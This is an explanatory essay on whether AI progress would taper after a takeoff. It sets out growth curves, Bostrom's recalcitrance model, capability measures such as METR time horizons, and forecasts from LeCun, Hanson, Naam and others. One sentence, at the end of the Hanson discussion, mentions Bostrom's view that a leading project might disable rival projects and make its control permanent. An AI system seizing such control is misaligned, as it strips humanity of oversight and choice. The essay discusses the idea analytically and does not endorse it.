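# Whether AI Progress Will Taper Off After a Takeoff, and What Forecasts Say About the Shape of Its Trajectory

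## What would it mean for AI progress to taper off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly over the past decade, and forecasters disagree about how it will progress from here. Some expect it to stall around human ability. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research, which would speed up progress, perhaps very sharply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that progress could accelerate and then slow as it nears limits. Judging these views requires evidence, but also clear definitions of "progress" and "slow", because a quantity can keep rising long after its rate of increase has begun to fall.

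### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers usually call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, calls the end point artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The term "takeoff" doesn't imply a particular speed or cause. It could last months or decades, and it could happen through larger versions of today's systems, new kinds of system, large collectives of AI agents working together, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems.

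In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Toby Ord of Oxford University points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this argument has an unstated premise, which is that the step has to repeat, with each machine better than the last at AI research.

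"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show that the explosion may not come even if AI can do all AI research. Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or self-improvement may be limited by other inputs, such as computing power or data.

Writers use both terms loosely. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, which is the broad sense given above. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects "full" recursive self-improvement with systems that can build their own successors entirely. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ more. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which can happen in a mathematical model but which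 Ord doubts anyone in the field literally expects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Whether progress later tapers off is a meaningful question only in this looser sense, because capabilities that have reached infinity can't grow any further.

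A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and training alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues single it out because developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, but usually have to wait years for factories to produce better hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the test as whether AI progress accelerates with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

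### Level, yearly gain and growth rate

The claim that AI progress is slowing could be about any of three quantities. The level is how capable AI is at a given date. The yearly gain is how much the level rises in a year. The growth rate is that gain as a percentage of the level.

The growth rate of AI capability can fall even when the yearly gain is constant. Suppose capability starts at 100 units and rises by 10 units every year. The growth rate is 10% at first. After ten years, when capability has reached 200 units, the rate is 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero even though capability has no ceiling. A falling growth rate is therefore weak evidence that AI is about to hit a limit. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant and the yearly gain keeps rising.

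The usual model of growth that does hit a limit is the S-curve, or logistic curve. If A is the level, K the ceiling and k the growth rate at the outset, the equation is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where dA/dt is the yearly gain at a given moment. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the gain.

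Take a curve that starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000 and at first doubles every year. (Doubling every year corresponds to k = 0.69, because a rate of 69% that compounds continuously adds up to 100% over twelve months.)

| Year | Level | Yearly gain at that moment | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 69% |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 67% |
| 10 | 506 | 173 | 34% |
| 15 | 970 | 20 | 2% |
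| 20 | 999 | 0.7 | 0.07% |

The growth rate falls from the first day, but too little to notice at first. After five years the level is 31, where uninterrupted doubling would have given 32. The yearly gain rises for about ten years and peaks at roughly 173 units a year, just as the level passes 500. In year seven, an observer could therefore truthfully report that progress is accelerating, because the yearly gain is rising, or that it is slowing, because the growth rate is falling. By year twelve both the gain and the growth rate are falling, but AI still improves every year, as it has throughout.

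An ordinary S-curve would produce the rise, peak and fall in pace that Bostrom suggests if "pace" means yearly gain, but not if it means growth rate, because an S-curve's growth rate is highest at the start. Something else would have to raise the growth rate first, and recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate.

On a path that tapers off, capability might start at 100 and grow by 20% in the first year, then by 50%, 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The yearly gains would be about 20, 60, 180, 288, 324, 194 and 58 units. The growth rate peaks in year three, but the yearly gain peaks in year five, when the growth rate has already halved. After year seven, capability is more than twelve times its starting value and still rising. The growth rate peaks first on any smooth path of this kind, because the yearly gain equals the growth rate multiplied by the level, and the level is still rising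 when the growth rate peaks. People who watch only the yearly gain will therefore date the peak in the growth rate too late.

A taper is a lasting fall in the pace of progress after a peak. A claim about a taper is incomplete without a definition of pace, as either a yearly gain or a growth rate. The fall must last, so a slow stretch between two generations of AI systems is not a taper. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which acceleration sustains itself for a while and then stops. A second spurt could follow the first.

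### What the graphs plot

Nobody has an instrument that reads off AI capability directly, so forecasters plot stand-ins.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to reach a fixed performance) about 3 times. Their product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, warning that each factor is uncertain. But effective compute is an input, and they leave open how capability will grow with it. Capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal step in capability might require ten times as much as the last, in which case exponential growth in effective compute would produce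 only steady yearly gains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, measures results instead. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a score, is a poor long-run measure because scores stop at 100%, so they can flatten even if AI progress has not slowed. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and success on a harder benchmark counts for more.

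The scale has no maximum, and its zero is arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to compute a percentage growth rate for the index. According to Epoch AI, the index can still be used to tell whether the number of points gained per year is rising or falling.

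Time horizons, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measure AI ability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the system should succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then worked out how each model's success depends on task length. An AI with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a human expert two hours. Because hours have a true zero, doublings and percentages are meaningful for time horizons, unlike for the ECI.

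The numbers are rough, though. METR (2026) puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and the error is larger for recent models. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

These measures follow differently shaped curves when plotted over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, found that estimated capability rises along a roughly straight line. Time horizons grow exponentially. The two trends are consistent because, when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A steady yearly gain on the ECI therefore means a steady growth rate in time horizons.

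Possibly neither picture is right. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units that stand for equal steps in capability. If hours of time horizon were such units, the move from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a larger advance than all progress from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. The ECI avoids that result, but the size of its steps depends on the curve Epoch AI assumes between capability and test scores. Ord makes the same point with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

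The date when progress is fastest depends on the scale used to measure it. In the worked example, an index that adds 5 points for every doubling of the level would rise by 5 points a year at the start, 2.5 in year ten and about 0.15 in year fifteen. Progress on the index slows from the start, even though annual gains in the underlying quantity rise for ten years. Both scales still rank systems in the same order, and a ceiling on the quantity is also a ceiling on its logarithm.

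If time horizons were on a plain S-curve and the link between the two measures held, the ECI's yearly gain could therefore only fall, and a real and sustained rise in it would need another explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models almost twice as fast as before. That finding also concerns the gain per year, and does not mean that the models are twice as capable.

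### Plateaus below and above human ability

The word "plateau" causes confusion in these debates because people use it for different outcomes. Genewein and colleagues ask whether progress will soon plateau near human level, while Ord writes of an intelligence explosion that plateaus many orders of magnitude above where it started. Takeoff never happens if AI levels off below human ability, whereas a plateau far above human ability would be the end of a takeoff that had already happened.

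An S-curve can level off below human ability or far above it, and its shape alone does not show which. In the worked example, AI levels off at 1,000 units. If human ability is 2,000 units, AI reaches only half of it. If human ability is 50 units, AI passes it before the end of the sixth year, when the growth rate is still close to its starting value and the largest yearly gains are about four years away, and ends up at twenty times the human level. AI has plateaued by year fifteen in both cases, so someone who knows only that it has plateaued knows almost nothing about what life is like in either world.

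The cost of AI computing could keep falling even if the best systems stopped becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

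## What did Bostrom suggest, and why would the curve bend?

In one chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that takeoff would probably be explosive, because AI systems would start doing the work of improving AI. He adds that this growth could not continue once a system came close to the physical limits of information processing. Together the two claims imply that the pace of progress would rise, peak and fall, though Bostrom doesn't describe that whole path and spends far more of the chapter on the rise.

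### Takeoff and crossover

Bostrom draws the capability of the best AI system as a curve over time. Takeoff begins at the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult in a developed country with the usual information sources and technical aids. He fixes this baseline at its 2014 level, so it doesn't rise if people become more capable. Further up is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the civilization baseline. The system might keep improving after that, so a taper could begin before or after takeoff ends.

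At some point the system may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. The crossover could be gradual, because the system might overtake its human researchers at one task after another.

He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He admits that nothing in history resembles a fast or moderate takeoff. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still thinks a slow takeoff improbable, and his argument starts from a simple rule:

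Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom says the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

The rule can't predict anything by itself. Any combination of effort and improvement implies some level of recalcitrance, so no observation could contradict the rule. It is useful because it splits a vague question into two clearer ones, about how effort and difficulty will change.

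The left-hand side is a gain per unit of time, not a percentage growth rate. It rises as long as optimization power grows by a larger percentage than recalcitrance. If optimization power goes up tenfold while recalcitrance triples, progress is still more than three times as fast. Recalcitrance can rise through most of a takeoff without slowing it down. The yearly gain starts to fall only when recalcitrance grows faster than optimization power, which could also happen because optimization power shrinks, for example if governments restricted AI research.

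### Why optimization power would rise

Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving an AI system to grow in two phases. At first, most of it comes from people. A system that has just reached human level looks very promising, so its developers work harder, hire more researchers and buy more computing power, and competitors start their own projects. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each increase in its capability increases the effort going into the next improvement.

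Bostrom works through three cases, where I is the system's intelligence, c is a constant amount of outside effort, and k is a constant recalcitrance.

| Who does the work | Optimization power | Recalcitrance | dI/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | I | k | I/k | Exponential growth |
| People alone | c | 1/I | cI | Exponential growth |
| People and the AI | c + I | 1/I | (c + I)I | Infinite intelligence at a finite date |

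If the AI does all the work of improving itself and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence follows I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. The doubling time depends on k, and Bostrom thinks intelligence could double in seconds in some scenarios.

Bostrom supposes that when people do all the work, a constant effort doubles the system's capability, I, every 18 months. This requires the system to become easier to improve as it gets better, with recalcitrance falling in proportion to 1/I.

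He then lets the AI join in while recalcitrance keeps falling. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as everyone else put together, so total effort is twice what it was. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18. By the same equation, the doublings after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Capability is a thousand times its crossover level just before month 18, and at month 18 the equation gives infinity. This is singular growth, and Bostrom doesn't take the endpoint literally. He writes that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system neared physical limits, "if not sooner". (He calls the assumption one of constant recalcitrance, which is a slip, because recalcitrance is falling in this case.)

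The singularity, the most dramatic result in the chapter, depends on the 18-month figure, which Bostrom takes from Moore's law combined with advances in software. In the version of Moore's law he uses, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. But chipmakers put more and more money and people into achieving that, and Bostrom concedes in a note that progress for a given amount of input has been slower. He suggests 18 months may be about right once software is included. On a slightly different reading of the history of computing, in which effort grew as fast as capability, recalcitrance would have been constant all along, and an AI that added its own effort would produce exponential growth with no singularity.

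### Where recalcitrance falls and where it climbs again

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could drop around human level, for several reasons. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and finding it would take the AI from well below human ability to well above it. A system that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but enormously faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A program that needs little hardware could run in thousands of copies as soon as its owners paid for more computers. Bostrom calls unused resources of this kind an overhang.

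None of these gains can continue indefinitely. An AI can learn the contents of the Library of Congress only once, and a developer that already owns most of the world's chips can't increase its computing power a thousandfold by buying more. Bostrom expects hardware to become more expensive as digital minds take up a growing share of the world's computers. New factories and better chips would later relieve the shortage, so recalcitrance could rise, fall and rise again within one takeoff.

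Bostrom describes the later rise in recalcitrance most fully for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. Once the first emulation works, engineers can improve it quickly by editing code, testing variations and reorganising how copies work together. Recalcitrance may then rise again, because they will have fixed the worst inefficiencies and tried the most promising variations, and scanning another brain will add little to a library of scans that already holds the skills they need. Laws could raise it further by limiting copying or by giving emulations rights and a minimum wage, although Bostrom thinks politics could equally well lower it.

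Bostrom is less specific about AI that isn't copied from a brain. He says different designs might have very different recalcitrance, and that nobody yet has a good description of how recalcitrance changes around human level. A year earlier, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as a set of open questions.

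Work doesn't always get harder near the end, either. Bostrom's own example is a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. A puzzle has a ceiling, but progress is quick right up to it. If AI research were like that, progress would stop abruptly without tapering first.

### Adding a ceiling to the rule

Bostrom gives no equation for the bend. A simple one, which isn't in his book, is to suppose that recalcitrance starts near k and climbs without limit as intelligence approaches a ceiling K:

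R = k / (1 − I/K)

At half the ceiling, improvement is twice as hard as at the start. At 90% of the ceiling it is ten times as hard, and at 99% a hundred times. If the AI does all the work, Bostrom's rule becomes

dI/dt = (I/k)(1 − I/K)

which is the logistic equation, with an initial growth rate of 1/k. Effort still rises at every moment, because the AI keeps getting more capable, but above half the ceiling difficulty rises faster. The yearly gain therefore peaks at K/2.

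Like any plain S-curve, this one has no peak in its growth rate. Bostrom's singular case, with the same ceiling added, has a peak in the growth rate as well as in the yearly gain:

dI/dt = (c + I)I(1 − I/K)

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the system's capability at the crossover. The growth rate climbs for about 18.1 months and peaks when capability is at roughly half the ceiling and doubling about every two days. The gain per unit of time peaks about a day later, at two-thirds of the ceiling. The system reaches 99% of the ceiling less than a week after the growth rate peaks. These figures depend on Bostrom's assumptions, but they show that a taper can be abrupt. In this scenario, people would have almost no chance to observe the slowdown before it was over.

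We can know that progress has a ceiling without knowing how high it is or when the curve will bend. On an S-curve that starts at 1 and at first doubles every 18 months, the yearly gain peaks after about 15 years if the ceiling is 1,000, and after about 30 years if it is a million. In the singular case, raising the ceiling from 1,000 times the crossover level to a million times delays the peak by only about three days, because growth is so fast by then. Knowing the ceiling's height would therefore help a great deal in dating the bend on the S-curve, but hardly at all in the singular case.

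If present physics is roughly right, a finite amount of matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing per second, so AI progress has some ceiling. But Bostrom puts the ultimate limits far beyond even a computer the size of a planet, so the existence of a ceiling gives no reason to expect a slowdown near human level.

Parts of a technology can also reach their ceilings at very different times. A commenter on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people learned decades ago to send information around the Earth at about the speed of light. No one can repeat that step, but communications technology still has plenty of room to improve in other ways. The commenter also allows that another kind of hardware might replace silicon, in which case silicon's ceiling would not be final.

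### Technological maturity

Bostrom calls the far end of the process technological maturity, a state in which nearly all physically attainable capabilities have been attained. A civilization in that state has little left to invent, so its yearly technological gain and growth rate must both be close to zero. The concept therefore implies that progress will taper at some point (or stop suddenly, as with the jigsaw), but it doesn't specify when.

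His later book *Deep Utopia* (March 2024) is about life in a "solved world" rather than how fast the great problems get solved. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed it as a question of where people would find meaning if AI went well. But in BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, he speaks of scenarios in which the economy doubles every few months. An economy that doubled every three months for ten years would grow about a trillionfold. Growth like that would have to reach some limit quite soon, so a taper is more or less unavoidable in the scenarios with the steepest rise.

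The closest thing in *Superintelligence* to an explicit rise and fall is in an endnote about space colonization rather than intelligence. Bostrom imagines a civilization sending out probes that settle everything within reach. The settled region is roughly a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so the volume added each year grows with the square of time. The resources gained each year follow the same pattern, with spikes as the probes reach new solar systems and galaxies. The yearly gain eventually enters a "final decline" to zero, because the universe is expanding too fast for the probes to reach anything more.

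Bostrom's "growth rate" is the amount of resources added each year, not a percentage. If a sphere's radius expands at a constant speed, the percentage growth rate of its volume keeps falling: after a century it is 3% a year, and after a millennium it is 0.3%. So a civilization could be technologically mature, no longer improving its technology, and still add more resources each year than the year before.

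Progress could also stop short of the physical maximum by choice. Bostrom considers a superintelligent "singleton", a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world. It might leave a technology undeveloped because the technology has no use, would take too many resources to develop, or could help rebels overthrow it. It would also lack the arms races that drive much research today. A graph of AI progress would look much the same whether progress tapered because of physical limits or by choice.

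Bostrom returned to these subjects in Atlantic Re:think's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a podcast with Nicholas Thompson released on 13 May. They discussed whether recursive self-improvement had arrived, and then the physical limits of intelligence and ceilings on computation.

### Is the case for a fast takeoff any good?

A dramatic taper requires a dramatic rise first, and critics have attacked that part of the chapter most. The researcher Katja Grace set out the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, and said she didn't think it held. In her version, Bostrom has to assume that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. He gives reasons why it might be low around human level, but they don't show that it will stay low beyond that level. An early increase in recalcitrance would make the curve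 bend sooner, perhaps before AI is far beyond human ability.

Grace thinks the most controversial step is an earlier one, from rapid progress at human level to explosive growth or a nearby crossover. In her example, suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the company makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback effect. If Google's products did nearly everything for its staff, including organising their thoughts, a 10% improvement might make them close to 10% more productive. The crossover requires an AI project to supply most of its own inputs, which Grace finds hard to imagine even for Google.

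Grace also looked at renewable energy for evidence that a surge of interest speeds up a technology. Government funding in rich countries rose sharply around 1980, after the oil crisis. The measures of progress she found had surprisingly little to do with the funding, and some were almost straight lines. This is one quick example, as she says herself, and it can't settle much, but it does count against assuming that more money and attention will produce proportionally more progress.

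A commenter on the post calls the chapter's case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak", arguing that the hardware and content overhangs are one-off gains that developers will probably have used up before AI reaches human level. The commenter sees no reason why anyone would build a system that can read the whole internet and not let it read until it was as clever as a person. Another commenter replies that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but admits that someone would then have to explain why the ability would arrive so suddenly.

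The critics have turned out to be largely right on this point. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet long before the models match people at everything, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware was already growing about 2.5-fold a year. Bostrom did allow that the first human-level AI might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply scale up, and he gave this as one reason why a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". One kind of hardware overhang remains, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

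The best reply to Grace is that the argument doesn't need an overhang. Bostrom says a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance were constant or rose moderately, provided optimization power grew quickly enough. The critical comment accepts this but objects that effort increases in many projects without making them rival the rest of the world. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort would grow or where the crossover lies. His equations assign no value to I, so they work equally well if the crossover is next year or never. The chapter makes a good case that progress would accelerate after a crossover, but a much weaker case that the crossover is close to human level.

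Grace notes a different objection from Robin Hanson, an economist who had already debated takeoff speed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He thinks intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many specialised parts. There is no single place to improve it, so a project would have to beat everyone else at thousands of separate innovations. Better tools for writing software would help its rivals too. A project that kept its inventions secret would also give up the income from selling them.

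Bostrom's best answer, in his next chapter, is about timing. He looks at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, and estimates that the leader was between one and 60 months ahead of its nearest rival. A fast takeoff would be over before most rivals had started. Even a one-year takeoff could leave them far behind. If it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a leader that starts six months ahead finishes in month 12, and its rival only reaches the crossover in month 15.

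I don't think this would move Hanson, and it shouldn't.

The three months of rapid progress after the crossover assume that one project's feedback loop is much stronger than everyone else's, which Hanson disputes. The historical examples show that leads of several months are common, but not that leads grow.

Hanson's objection has little effect on whether progress as a whole would rise and then taper. He accepts that smarter machines could greatly speed up economic growth, and the feedback in Bostrom's equations could work across a whole industry as well as inside one company. But a ceiling matters to the dispute over whether a single project would win. If every project faces the same physical limits, the leader slows down first and the others catch up, unless the leader has used its months-long lead to stop them. Bostrom thinks it might well do that, by disabling the competing projects and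 making its control permanent.

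## Which other trajectories do forecasters consider?

Many forecasters expect something other than a rise, a peak and a taper. Some think AI will stall under today's methods, others that it will keep growing at a constant percentage rate, and others that it will enter runaway growth. They also define progress differently, some as how capable the best systems become and others as how fast the rest of the economy puts those systems to use.

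### A plateau under present methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He would rather build systems that use video and other sensory data to learn to predict the effects of their actions.

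He also has a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each word, its chance of getting through n words without one is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer comes out right 37% of the time, and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time.

That argument works only if models cannot recover from their mistakes. A model that notices an error and corrects it can finish a long task even if single steps are unreliable, and time horizons could hardly have grown as they have if models never recovered. There is also evidence against the argument about text. In 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly.

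LeCun could be wrong about both examples and still be right that language models will stall. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for human-level AI. But they distinguish extending that approach, for instance with better memory or the ability to keep learning after training, from replacing it with a new kind of system. LeCun expects a replacement, but many researchers are working on extensions, and nobody has shown that those will fail.

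If he is right, language models might spend the next five years improving at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, while remaining poor at learning from new experience. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) include a more complete stall among their four scenarios for 2030 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies go on finding uses for them. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, so that plateau reflected cost and practicality rather than an absolute limit, and the same might be true of an AI plateau.

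One part of this scenario is already out of date. In it, AI in 2030 has a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about four hours. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 already achieves this on tasks of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks of about twelve. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### One method after another

LeCun predicts only that one method will stop producing progress. If researchers find a better method, AI's long-run path is a series of S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens.

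The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes the history of computing as a succession of technologies. Engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar grew roughly exponentially or faster throughout. Genewein and colleagues likewise think AI researchers will probably change paradigm when they hit the ceiling of the current one, but they consider the timing and effects of such a change nearly impossible to predict.

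The path depends on how often new methods arrive and how much each one raises the ceiling on capability. Suppose every new method raises it tenfold. If one arrives every five years, capability grows by an average of 58% a year, and over long periods the steps look like smooth exponential growth. If the gaps stretch to ten years and then twenty, average growth drops to 26% and then 12%. The gaps can also shrink, and Hobbs and colleagues give the example of DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

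Someone who expects a series of S-curves can't predict much about the next five years without knowing how close today's methods are to their limits. A few slow years would be consistent with this view.

### Steady growth and slow adoption

A simpler forecast is that AI keeps growing at its recent percentage rate. This assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, and that these improvements keep raising capability as they have so far. Genewein and colleagues think the current pace might last until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They think it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then.

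In the OECD paper's "Progress Continues" scenario, time horizons on software tasks keep doubling every seven months and reach 24 days by mid-2030. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. Other abilities grow more slowly. The length of time a car can drive itself doubles only every 20 months, so in the same scenario cars can drive for about one day without human help.

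AI capabilities could grow steadily without causing rapid change outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing AI methods from turning them into products and getting those products adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades because people, companies and regulators change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is one of their examples. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years.

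Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal technology", so AI could transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did and still be normal in their sense, if the change took decades. Genewein and colleagues understate the idea when they describe a normal technology as one with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

Their view is mostly about adoption, so it fits several of the capability curves. Over the next five years they would expect much better AI systems, uneven use of them and no sudden jump in the productivity of whole economies. Their view is weakest on AI research itself, because AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change before using their own systems to build better ones. If that were enough to produce a takeoff, slow adoption everywhere else wouldn't prevent it.

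### Feedback that fades and feedback that runs away

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, eventually without human help. He still doesn't expect an intelligence explosion, because he thinks returns will keep diminishing, with each round of improvement contributing less to the next. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

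On this view, automating research raises the growth rate temporarily, though capability can keep rising after the boost fades. Naam expects progress in the coming years to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, with superhuman ability in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check their own answers. He doesn't expect superhuman judgment everywhere else to follow automatically, but he allows that a major conceptual breakthrough could change his forecast.

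Runaway growth requires the opposite assumption, that each round of improvement makes the next at least as easy. Genewein and colleagues trace the mathematical version, singular growth, to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The best-known recent story of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. According to Naam, *AI 2040*, a related project, still describes that scenario as roughly the expected future.

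On the runaway view, the next five years could contain the entire takeoff. Progress would then slow, because frictions normally turn this kind of growth into an S-curve, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Fading and runaway growth therefore both end in a taper. Forecasters who disagree about which is coming disagree about how far AI will get before it slows, which could be slightly past human ability or enormously beyond it.

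### Two readings of economic history

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI project could outgrow the world, but he takes very fast growth seriously. He describes economic history as a sequence of exponential modes, in which the growth rate stayed roughly constant within each mode and jumped at the start of the next. In his rounded figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

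Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 67 times as fast as farming ones. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson thinks machines that can replace human workers, including software emulations of human brains, could cause such a jump.

People would get little warning from economic statistics. If the new mode starts in a sector that produces 0.1% of world output and doubles every month, that sector would be as large as the rest of the economy after ten months. So on Hanson's account, the next five years might bring either ordinary growth of a few percent a year or a jump to the new mode.

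Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and estimates of output in the distant past are largely guesswork. Hanson himself said in 2000 that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

The writer Magnus Vinding looks at the same history and expects no explosion. He distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. Sending a spaceship to the Moon takes mines, factories, instruments and a great deal of energy as well as clever people. Human brains have not become noticeably better in the past 20,000 years, and some people who lived before then may have had larger ones. Vinding concludes that better tools and accumulated culture produced most of our progress, and that removing the cognitive bottleneck would leave many others in place.

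Vinding's most direct evidence is that growth has slowed while computers have become more powerful. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and scientists and engineers use them constantly. If thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up. Instead, average growth in the world economy fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Vinding finds similar declines in the growth of energy production and of the fastest supercomputers. He thinks each slowdown is weak evidence by itself, but that together they make a future growth explosion doubtful, and that the period of fastest growth may already be over.

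"Fastest" here means the growth rate, because the much larger economy of the 2010s added more output each year than that of the 1960s. World population growth also fell, from about 2% a year to a little over 1%, which explains part of the slowdown. An economy in which AI systems did the work would not depend on births in the same way, because the systems' owners could copy them.

The argument from computers has a second problem. A machine that multiplies a million times faster than a person doesn't help much if people still have to do the rest of the work. Growth could stay slow until AI can do nearly all of the work and only then speed up, and the past few decades would look the same whether or not that speed-up is coming. Vinding's stronger point is that better software doesn't build power stations by itself. His view implies that even AI better than people at every mental task would leave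 growth close to its existing trend. Over the next five years, he would expect familiar, gradual improvement.

### How official and laboratory scenarios divide the possibilities

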